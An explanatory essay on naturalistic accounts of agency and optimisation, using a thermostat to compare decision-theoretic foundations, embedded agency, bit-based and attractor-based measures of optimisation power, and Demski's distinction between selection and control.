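# Agency as a natural phenomenon: optimisation, representation and endorsement

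## What a naturalistic account of agency has to explain

An agent, in the most general sense, is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. This definition doesn't settle which physical things have the capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency in a very broad sense is virtually everywhere, because anything that enters into a causal relationship acts on something else, as a river acts on its banks. People who ask whether a bacterium, a company or a trained neural network is an agent mean something narrower. They usually ask because the answer affects a decision, such as whether to rely on the thing, since an agent may reach its goal by a route that nobody foresaw.

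A naturalistic account of agency tries to explain agency in terms of physical processes. It does not assume that a system has beliefs, preferences or purposes, since whether it has any is part of what the account must determine. The philosophy of action and decision theory already describe agents in detail, but both assume that the system has reasons or preferences, so they do not address whether it does.

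### A thermostat and some vocabulary

A thermostat that controls the heater in one room is a good test case because nobody disputes how it works. When the sensor's reading is too low, a switch turns the heater on; when the reading is high enough, the switch turns it off. By morning the room's temperature has settled in one of 20 one-degree bands between 5 and 25 °C, and the people who use the room want it in the band from 20 to 21 °C. It is an open question whether the device has a goal of its own in any sense, whether the state of its sensor is about the temperature, and whether its switching deserves anyone's trust.

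A probability distribution assigns a number to each possible outcome, with the numbers adding up to one. Someone who knows nothing about the room might give each of its 20 temperature bands a probability of 1/20. The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A given B, and equals the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If this person learns that the room ended above 15 °C, that rules out half of the bands, and the probability of 20–21 °C rises from 1/20 to 1/10.

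A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by some standard, such as 1 for the wanted band and 0 for all the others. The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability, and expected utility is the expected value of utility. Suppose the wanted band has probability 0.5 if the heater runs all night and 0.1 if it stays off. The expected utilities are then 0.5 and 0.1, so running the heater has the higher expected utility. Mathematicians write "argmax" for picking the input at which a function is greatest. The probabilities and utilities can belong entirely to an onlooker, so none of this requires anything in the room to have a mind.

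### Acting for reasons

The usual view of action in analytic philosophy goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in general through intentional action. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting him is still her action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". On their early view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which means that the agent has a goal and a view of how to attain it, and that the two together make sense of what she does. Davidson's work also led to a causal theory, now the standard one. It holds that an event is an intentional action if mental states that rationalise it, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, also cause it in the right way rather than by a fluke.

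The causal theory does not by itself settle whether a thermostat acts intentionally. The state of the thermostat's sensor causes a switch to close, which causes the room to warm up. This is an intentional action only if the sensor's state is something like a belief and some other part of the device is something like a desire, and philosophers disagree about how to decide whether they are. Most defenders of the theory are realists, who hold that a system has beliefs only if it has the right internal states with the right contents. Davidson himself thought that having beliefs required language. Daniel Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is appropriate whenever it supports successful predictions, and he called predicting a system this way taking the intentional stance. But even a good prediction can leave the question open. Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation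 in terms of drives, which need no representational content, is sometimes as good as one in terms of desires.

Another objection to the standard theory is that it is too demanding, since some simple organisms seem to act without having mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender can reply that the theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds, including what some authors call minimal agency. This reply is fair, but it provides no way to tell which physical systems have the more basic kinds, which is the question that matters here.

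### Preferences over options that nobody faces

Decision theory looks more promising because it is exact and derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes the orthodox view, held by Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, as taking preference over acts with uncertain outcomes to be the fundamental concept.

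An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how numbers come out of preferences. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out by how much, one imagines a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and looks for the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If the chance is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale: with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, its utility is 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this procedure works for the whole set of lotteries exactly when her preferences satisfy four axioms:

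- Completeness: she can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its chance.
- Independence: whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to which of them she prefers.

In this theorem, the chances are given as part of the lotteries. In 1954, Savage derived the agent's probabilities as well. He distinguished states of the world, which the agent can't control, from outcomes, which she cares about, and defined an act as any function from states to outcomes. Her preferences among acts then reveal her beliefs. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she thinks heads is more likely. But to obtain a unique probability function, Savage has to assume that she ranks every function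 from states to outcomes, an assumption John Broome named the Rectangular Field Assumption. One of these functions assigns "miserable wet stroll" to both rain and dry weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, this is not something an agent "could even in principle choose to do or perform".

For the thermostat, suppose the night is either mild or frosty and the outcomes are 20 temperature bands. An act in Savage's sense assigns an outcome to each kind of weather, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 acts. One of them has the room end at 24–25 °C on frosty nights and at 5–6 °C on mild ones. With ten kinds of weather there are 20^10 acts, or about ten trillion. Leaving the heater on or off all night accounts for only two of them, and clever switching adds some more. Even these counts are too low, because Savage's axioms require events of arbitrarily small probability,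 which a finite list of weathers cannot supply.

The surplus is a modest problem, because Savage also requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state where it occurs. The description of an outcome must therefore include everything that affects its value. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, so some act assigns lemonade in hot weather to a state in which the weather is cold. Describing outcomes more fully to meet the requirement produces more of these contradictory acts.

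Later work has eased this difficulty, so the nonsensical acts do not refute the whole approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites two results. Richard Bradley obtained one much like Savage's without the Rectangular Field Assumption, by adding structure to the set of options. The other, by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, needs only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

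The harder problem is where the preferences come from. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, as some economists hold, the evidence for it has to come from choices, and for most of the options the theory requires there are no choices to observe. Abram Demski, whose account of agency recurs in the rest of this report, objects that presenting an agent with these options would usually mean taking it out of its environment. We cannot offer a thermostat a lottery ticket, for example. Most philosophers instead understand a preference as a judgement that explains choices, but then the theory assumes that the agent has mental attitudes, when the question was whether something like a thermostat has any. Savage's method also needs some of the agent's beliefs at the start, because his central axiom is reasonable only if the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker's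 decision to quit affects how long she is likely to live, so lifespans cannot serve as the states in her case. Whoever sets up the problem must therefore already know which events she regards as independent of what she does.

### An agent that is part of its environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces a further difficulty to how the usual models separate the agent from the world. Its example of a separate agent is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she wants to change. She has no function to feed inputs into, and her action is one more fact about that world.

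Alexei resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Apart from self-improvement, a real thermostat resembles Emmy in these respects. Its sensor warms up with the wall behind it, and calling the heater its output assumes a boundary between agent and room that is not given by physics.

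Ordinary decision theory can fail for an agent of this kind. Suppose a program can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. If the program knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. The expected utility of taking the five is then undefined, because it depends on a conditional probability of 0/0, so the program cannot compare the two options.

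An agent that reasons by proof can end up choosing the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof that taking the five yields more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". A proof of S would make the program take the five. S would then be true, the first half because the five is worth $5, and the second because logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" clause is false. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program can prove this. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five.

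Some decision theorists have tried to let the agent back into the world. In the framework that Jeffrey published in 1965, and for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, preferences range over propositions, including propositions about what the agent herself does. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways p₁, p₂, … in which it can come true, weighted by conditional probability:

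Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends Jeffrey's framework on grounds of richness and austerity. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can entertain, about herself as well as the world, and austerity requires it to leave out whatever she considers impossible. Savage's theory fails on both counts, since it gives the agent no probabilities for her own acts and makes her rank acts she considers impossible, such as deciding by coin flip whether a nuclear attack occurs. But in Jeffrey's theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely, so an observer can infer less about an agent's beliefs from her preferences.

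Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, finds another gap: Jeffrey's framework does not represent how an agent identifies her options. Roughly, he proposes that she regards a matter as under her control when her probabilities for the ways it could go track how desirable she finds them. However, this is naturalism in the first person, because what counts as natural depends on how the agent believes the world works, and Herrmann assumes an ideally rational agent who has such beliefs. He addresses how someone who knows she is an agent can also see herself as part of nature. Someone looking at a thermostat has the opposite problem, since she knows it is part of nature and has to work out whether it is an agent.

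### Starting from the observer

Demski's more recent proposal models what it is for one agent to regard something else as an agent, in an attempt to formalise Dennett's intentional stance. The probabilities are the observer's own. She is uncertain about the system's behaviour, and treating that behaviour as a choice is her interpretation. This also usually avoids the division by zero, because an observer is seldom certain in advance what the system will do. The proposal still uses the tools of expected utility. In an earlier essay, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski had already tried to criticise one common view of expected utility theory while staying close to the theory itself.

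The account defines optimisation in terms of endorsement, and representation in terms of optimisation. An observer endorses a system's conclusion if she would adopt it on learning of it. She regards a thermostat as optimising for a warm room if she would copy its setting of the switch, supposing she wanted a warm room herself. A state represents whatever some optimising process shaped it to reflect, which is a version of what philosophers call teleosemantics. One therefore cannot work out what the thermostat is optimising for by starting from what its sensor's reading means.

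The account does, however, assume the observer's beliefs from the start. Demski acknowledges this and hopes that a later representation theorem will derive them, so that the observer and the system she observes are the same type of thing. So far he has a sketch but no theorem. This isn't a problem for somebody judging a particular thermostat, since she has beliefs to judge it by, but it leaves the account unfinished as an explanation of agency in purely physical terms.

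## Measuring how strongly a system optimises

Demski's definition of optimisation is a variation on an older one based only on results. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed that a system optimises strongly if it reaches an outcome that would have been very unlikely without it. This strength can be expressed as a number, and much of the later debate is about what one must know to calculate it.

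### Counting bits

The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best by the system's preferences, or by the goal one wants to test it against.
2. Choose a baseline, which is a probability distribution over outcomes that describes what would happen without optimisation.
3. Add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached.
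4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum. The result is the system's optimisation power in bits.

If the system reaches outcome x, then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities are often extremely small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

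Suppose the thermostat brings the room to 20–21 °C, the best of the 20 bands. If the baseline gives every band the same probability, the chance of doing at least this well is 1/20, and the thermostat scores log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. If the room ends up at 19–20 °C instead, the score depends on the ranking. If bands rank by their distance from the best one, three bands are at least as good as 19–20 °C, and the score is log₂(20/3), or about 2.7 bits. If only the best band matters, the other 19 tie for last place, so every band is at least as good as the one reached and the score is zero.

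Scores for independent tasks add up because their probabilities multiply. Thirty successful nights therefore score about 130 bits in total, although the device is no better than it was on the first night. Yudkowsky discusses a similar ambiguity with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the program has to optimise each game separately. A score in bits means little without the period and the task it covers.

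Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimising process produced the outcome, since the outcome would be very surprising without one. A commenter on his post objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, because it uses the probability of a result at least this good when it should compare how well each hypothesis predicts the actual result. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right. The score measures how far a result exceeds the baseline, and we need further assumptions to infer the probability that an optimiser is present.

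Yudkowsky adds two conditions for describing something as an optimiser. First, the description has to save words overall. One can always claim that somebody wanted a random-looking string of 30 coin flips, but stating the wanted string takes as long as stating the flips. Second, there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. For example, we can say that a coin always lands heads without adding that it wants to. According to Yudkowsky, describing a system as an optimiser is useful when disturbances stop us from predicting its intermediate steps but not its final outcome. The thermostat meets this condition if people open windows at odd hours, since an onlooker can't predict when the heater will switch on but can still predict the temperature in the morning.

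### The choice of baseline

The uniform baseline has little to do with how rooms behave. Suppose, as before, that the room reaches the wanted band with probability 0.1 if the heater stays off and 0.5 if it runs all night. If people without a thermostat would leave the heater on three nights in eight, the room would reach the wanted band a quarter of the time, and the thermostat is worth 2 bits. Other baselines give other answers:

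| Baseline | Probability of 20–21 °C | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 bands equally likely | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| Heater off all night | 0.10 | 3.3 bits |
| Heater on three nights in eight | 0.25 | 2.0 bits |
| Heater on all night | 0.50 | 1.0 bit |
| Forecast by someone who knows about the thermostat | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |

The thermostat does the same thing in every row. The score also depends on the range of possible outcomes. If the scale ran from −15 to 25 °C, a uniform baseline would cover 40 bands and the score would rise to 5.3 bits. Stuart Armstrong, who has written several critiques of the measure, credits Tim Tyler with a more extreme case. A program has to print a non-negative whole number, the smaller the better, so it prints 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and about 66 if it is limited to twenty, though the task is no harder.

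The last row of the table leads to Demski's objection. Yudkowsky's example is a friend who drives him to the airport through unfamiliar streets. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival. The natural baseline is a car that turns at random at every junction, which would rarely reach the airport. Yudkowsky, however, believes the car will arrive whichever turns it takes, because he knows that the driver is competent. To construct the baseline, he has to forget the driver's competence while keeping everything else he knows. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would first have to identify the agent, and so would have to contain an agency detector. The measure could then be used to confirm that a suspected agent is one, but not to find agents in the first place. Demski's own account instead uses the observer's actual beliefs as the baseline.

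One commenter on Demski's essay replied that people do this kind of forgetting easily. To judge how competent a friend is, they imagine what a typical person would do in the same situation and compare that with what the friend does. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical account of how, especially one that doesn't rely on some other way of detecting agents.

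How serious this objection is depends on the system being judged. A thermostat is easy to remove, and a few weeks of morning temperatures without it would provide a reasonable baseline. One still has to decide what replaces it, since a heater stuck on and a heater stuck off give different scores. The objection is much more serious when the question is whether a large trained network contains an optimiser, because nobody knows which part to remove.

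### Rare outcomes and good outcomes

*How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) points out that the score measures how rare an outcome is, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to hit than the best human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong did not think such an AI would be one to fear. A commenter replied that the gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement. That is a fair defence of the measure as a description of what happened, but working out how much difference a system makes requires a second number for the value of the outcome.

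Rarity also doesn't measure difficulty. Another commenter compared two tasks, finding a number that gives a required total when added to a given number, and finding values for the variables in a logical formula that give it a required truth value. The first needs only subtraction, while no efficient general method is known for the second. Yet one can choose examples of each that a random guess is equally likely to solve, and then a pocket calculator scores as highly as a program that could solve a vast class of hard problems. The measure also includes a system's resources. Armstrong notes that a foolish king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, but he doesn't count this as a fault, because he wants to know how powerful a system actually is.

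Uncertain outcomes cause a more technical problem, because averaging the bits of the possible outcomes can give the same score to options of very different value. Armstrong considers eight equally likely states, X₀ to X₇, with utilities from 0 to 7. Reaching X₄ scores 1 bit, X₆ scores 2 and X₇ scores 3, so an even chance of X₄ or X₇ averages 2 bits, the same as X₆. If the utility of X₇ rises to ten trillion, the ranking and therefore the bits stay the same, but the gamble becomes far better than X₆. If the utility of X₆ then rises to ten trillion minus one, X₆ becomes far better than the gamble, but both still score 2 bits. Treating each gamble as a separate outcome doesn't work either, because a certain X₇ would then be a single point among infinitely many gambles, with baseline probability zero and an infinite score.

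Replacing the ranking with utilities creates another problem, because the result can depend on the scale used. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines a measure on which each extra unit of expected utility counts as one extra bit. If the people in the room rate their comfort from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the thermostat's score becomes a hundred times as high. The post argues for a measure that uses utilities, ignores the choice of scale, and doesn't depend too much on how bad the worst outcome is, but it does not provide one.

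In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski regarded Armstrong's problems as technical ones that call for better formulas, and this seems right for most of them. But Armstrong also raised a difficulty close to Demski's own. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists, so to compare a warm room that has a thermostat with one that doesn't, someone must decide which differences to ignore.

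### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and that continues to do so despite perturbations. The system includes both the optimiser and whatever it optimises, so Flint does not need to remove the optimiser from its surroundings.

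One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges to the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. Flint takes the basin to be every number the variable can hold. This is too broad, since an estimate of −1 leads the program to −√2, where the function is also zero. But the example still supports his point, because any positive estimate of moderate size leads back to √2.

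People building a house also form an optimising system together with their site, their materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a wall at night, they put it back the next day. Billiard balls don't behave like this. Move one while they are rolling, and they come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit, so it doesn't qualify either. A ball in a valley does qualify, but only weakly, since a barrier on the slope will stop it. If a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom is added, the system can also overcome barriers. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, and describes it by three features:

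- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and the size of the disturbances, without changing where it ends up.
- Duality is the extent to which one can tell the part that optimises from the part it optimises. The robot and the ball are easy to tell apart. A tree grows towards its full size and can resprout after someone cuts its trunk, but no part of it does the optimising.
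- Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can do this to the robot. No such change will make the ball roll somewhere else, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells.

The bottle cap shows how this differs from counting bits. Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions absurdly make a bottle cap an optimiser, because it keeps water inside the bottle when the molecules could be almost anywhere. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so if the baseline gives each one an independent, even chance of being outside, the cap scores 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Flint excludes the cap because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside and stays inside, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets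 out.

Demski suggested in 2019 that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps low and thermostats high. Flint's test sorts these two cases correctly, although it doesn't supply a number. In the thermostat case, the system is the room, the heater and the thermostat, and the target is a room temperature of 20–21 °C. Suppose someone opens a window, the room cools to 14 °C, and the thermostat turns on the heater. If the heater can keep the room 12 degrees warmer than the outside air with the window open, the room returns to the target range on a 10 °C night. On a 0 °C night it settles at about 12 °C, because the open window has pushed the system out of its basin of attraction. The system is also fairly dualistic and easy to retarget, since anyone can turn the dial.

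However, a room with no heater also passes the test. Whatever temperature it starts at, it drifts towards the temperature outside, and opening a window only speeds this up. In dynamical systems theory, such a target is called an attractor, and attractors are very common. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the topic, lists this as a difficult case for most definitions, because people are interested in optimisation that is unusual, surprising or impressive. Retargetability separates the two rooms better, because turning a dial changes the temperature the heated room settles at, while the unheated room would settle at a different temperature only if the temperature outside changed.

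Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Flint's post, thinks the definition leaves out learning, which she considers essential to agency. In her view, an agent can steer many different environments towards its goal without knowing in advance which of them it is in. She argues that without this requirement, the dangers of optimising systems would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies. Passing Flint's test therefore doesn't show that a system learns, since a thermostat with fixed settings can pass it in many rooms without learning anything about them.

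The test can also miss cases of optimisation. A commenter described a program that minimises a function by solving an equation for the lowest point in a single step. This is a textbook case of optimisation, but the program has no running estimate to disturb, so it is hard to see what its basin would be. Commenters also noted that if the target need only be smaller than the basin, leaving out a single state might be enough, and that one can enlarge a basin at will by adding variables to the description that the system always resets to zero. A natural repair is to compare the size of the basin with that of the target. For the thermostat the ratio is 20 to 1 if all bands count equally, and its logarithm is the same 4.3 bits that the uniform baseline gave. Flint's test removes the need to delete the agent, but getting a number from it still requires deciding how to weight the possible configurations.

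### Effects at a distance

A definition of optimisation also has to exclude trivial cases such as rocks, since one can claim that any system is optimising for exactly what it does. In *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022), John Wentworth therefore counts only optimisation of things far away from the system. He represents the world as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Two parts of the graph are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them, so "far" can refer to time as well as space. Someone planning a party, for example, is optimising something weeks away. When a commenter objected that bacteria follow chemicals right next to them, Wentworth answered that they are optimising their own future state, which is far in the graph from what they do now.

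Most small influences fade on the way through the layers. Wentworth showed earlier, in what he calls the Telephone Theorem, that distant parts interact only through a summary, usually a small one, of the information that survives every step. He proposes to define a system's actions as whatever it contributes to this summary. The click of the thermostat's switch and the eddies of warm air above the heater are gone by morning, but some of the heat remains. The definition also makes it less important where the system ends, because the room receives the same summary whether we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include the heater.

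Wentworth later added a measure in bits. It compares a layer's actual probability distribution, with the optimiser at work, to a reference distribution. The measure is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(actual probability/reference probability), weighted by the actual probabilities. If a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and tipping the box leaves it equally likely to be in any of 4, the divergence is 2 bits. He proved that this number cannot increase from one layer to the next, provided the two cases differ only in the optimiser.

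For example, suppose the reference is a fair coin that decides whether the heater runs all night, and the optimiser always runs it. Measured at the switch, the difference between them is 1 bit. Always running the heater raises the probability that the room reaches the wanted temperature band from 0.3 to 0.5, so if we record only whether the room reached that band, the difference is about 0.13 bits.

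A thermostat is harder to analyse this way because it reacts to the room. Suppose that half of all nights are cold, and that the room reaches the wanted band only if the heater runs on cold nights and stays off on mild ones. A thermostat that always gets this right runs the heater on half of the nights, as often as the coin does, so the divergence at the switch is zero. But the room now always reaches the wanted band, compared with half the time under the coin, so the divergence there is 1 bit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the thermostat's switch carries information about the weather. The same switch setting therefore leads to different results under the thermostat and the coin. If we include the weather in the first layer, the missing bit appears there. If we measured only the outputs of such a system, we would find no optimisation.

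Wentworth presents distance as a necessary condition, not a full definition. He does not prove that some systems meet it and others fail, address robustness to changes in the environment, or settle where to draw the boundary. A commenter imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, so that the rock affects distant things. Wentworth replied that the post wasn't meant to handle that case.

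### Choosing between the tests

The three tests require different knowledge and make different mistakes:

| Test | What one needs to know | Cases it gets wrong or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | A ranking of outcomes, and a baseline without the system | Scores bottle caps very highly, and scores easy and hard problems alike |
| Flint's optimising systems | The possible configurations, a target set, and the effects of disturbances | Counts an unheated room, and has trouble with one-step solvers |
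| Wentworth's distance | A causal graph, and a reference distribution if one wants a number | Does not decide whether a rock that guides a person is an optimiser |

Flint's test is the best place to start for a device that one can handle, because we can disturb the system in several ways and see whether it comes back. But the test applies only to the whole system. Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. To find out how much one part contributes, we must compare the system with and without it, which means choosing a baseline after all. A score in bits is useful for this if we state the baseline with it.

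None of the tests works well for a system that pursues a target and fails. Adam Shimi, commenting on Wentworth's post, observed that an incompetent agent may not look like an agent at all unless one already understands its mechanism, and that this is the real difficulty rather than telling a rock from a human. On the 0 °C night with the window open, the thermostat runs the heater continuously and the room stays at about 12 °C. If we rank the bands by distance from the target, 13 of the 20 are at least as good as 12–13 °C, so the thermostat scores only 0.6 bits against a uniform baseline. It scores much higher against the same night with the heater off, when the room would almost certainly have been colder. The thermostat is working just as it does on a mild night, but one couldn't tell that from a single morning's temperature without knowing about the window.

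## Telling selection from control

A score in bits compares an outcome with everything else that could have happened. Some optimisers produce many of these alternatives and test them before settling on one. A thermostat produces only one night's temperatures, so we have to imagine the alternatives. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski uses "selection" for optimisation that tries out explicit alternatives, and "control" for optimisation that steers along the one path it takes. He wrote the essay because he often saw people make mistakes by confusing the two.

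### The two prototypes

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, a method for problems with too many possible solutions to check. The program constructs a candidate solution, such as a timetable, and scores it. It makes a small random change and scores the result. It keeps any improvement, and early in the run it also keeps some changes for the worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck. After many rounds it outputs a single candidate. The program can construct any candidate directly and score it, although scoring may be slow. A candidate's score doesn't depend on what the program tried before, and bad early candidates do no harm because only the output matters.

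The simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts some things and rejects others. It runs only once, so it can't optimise much. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering over many generations.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which adjusts its fins in response to its sensor readings. It flies only one route, so it can't try many and keep the best. It gets full feedback only when it hits or misses, although the readings along the way usually help a great deal. Each turn affects the result and limits which turns are possible later.

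The distinction matters for measuring optimisation power. For simulated annealing, the problem supplies the candidates and the scoring function, and a candidate drawn at random is a natural baseline. If the program finds the single best of 1,024 candidates, it scores 10 bits. For the missile, someone has to imagine flights that never took place and decide how likely each one was. The missile may also contain nothing that specifies what counts as a good flight. In that case, an observer has to infer a utility function from the missile's behaviour, or pick one and measure success by that.

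Selection isn't always easy to measure either. David Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019) discusses gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. It starts from one setting of the network's parameters and repeatedly makes the small changes that would reduce the error fastest. The possible settings form a continuum, so the number of candidates depends on how finely one divides it. Gradient descent examines only a tiny part of that continuum. Manheim imagines one optimiser that explores a small region in fine detail, and a coarser one that finds a far better region elsewhere. The coarser one is clearly more powerful, but he doesn't know how to express this in a measure like Yudkowsky's.

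### Purpose as feedback

Engineers had built control processes long before anyone contrasted them with selection. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, mentions domestic thermostats and the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one. Cybernetics, the field that grew out of this idea, applied it to machines, animals and people.

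Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, describe an object's behaviour by how the object and its surroundings affect each other, and leave out its internal structure. They call active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but one can also fire it at random, so the purpose is not part of how the gun works. They do call some machines intrinsically purposeful, such as a torpedo that seeks its target.

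The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which its current error determines its next correction. If it is heading 8 degrees to the right of the target and each correction removes half of the error, the error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo ends up 12 degrees to the left, then 18 to the right, and keeps swinging more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared these growing swings to those of patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

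They also distinguished feedback that involves prediction from feedback that doesn't. An amoeba follows what it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Some purposeful movements, such as a snake's strike at a frog, are too fast for feedback to correct once they have started. The strike would still be control in Demski's sense, since the snake has to commit to one movement. However, a classification that ignores internal structure can't separate a missile that steers by a formula from one that searches through possible routes. Much of the later disagreement is about how much this difference matters.

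### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about optimisers that arise inside trained systems. Its definition of an optimiser requires an internal search through possible outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. This excludes bottle caps, as the definition's authors intended. Demski objected that it also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants, and he described a series of five systems to show how much lies in between:

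| System | Feedback loop | Explicit target | Model of the world | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Plant | Yes, many | None apparent | None apparent | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Simple | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bottle cap may do its one job very well, but it has no meaningful sensors and no actuators, the parts a system uses to act on its surroundings. A commenter replied that a cap is arguably a simple controller until it breaks, because it pushes back harder as the pressure inside rises. The reply is right about the pressure, but the cap still fails Flint's test for the water.

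The thermostat adds a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting errors. A real one also has a dial that shows the target temperature, but the dial isn't essential. A device could have many sensors and many kinds of correction without any single part representing the target. Plants seem to be like this, and they achieve complicated results in complicated environments.

A guided missile can use a simple model of the world to keep track of its target. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but he assumed that any planning they do relies on formulas. If so, a missile can calculate how to reach an explicit objective without being an optimiser by the paper's definition, because it doesn't search.

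A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and every move counts. But it chooses each move by selection, evaluating a very large number of possible moves separately. Demski thinks putting search inside a controller is the best known way to make it very powerful. Such a controller clearly resembles an agent, but he thinks the resemblance begins somewhere earlier in the series.

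*Risks from Learned Optimization* focuses on search, and one of its authors gave a reason for this in reply. When a system that searches receives a very different input, it will still look for an output that scores well, whereas a controller without search seems more likely to stop working altogether. For example, a thermostat whose switch is wired backwards will keep heating a room that is already too hot. A device that searched through switch settings, and whose model included the new wiring, would choose the other setting. But the author had little confidence in the argument, since a system might cope with a wide range of situations without any search.

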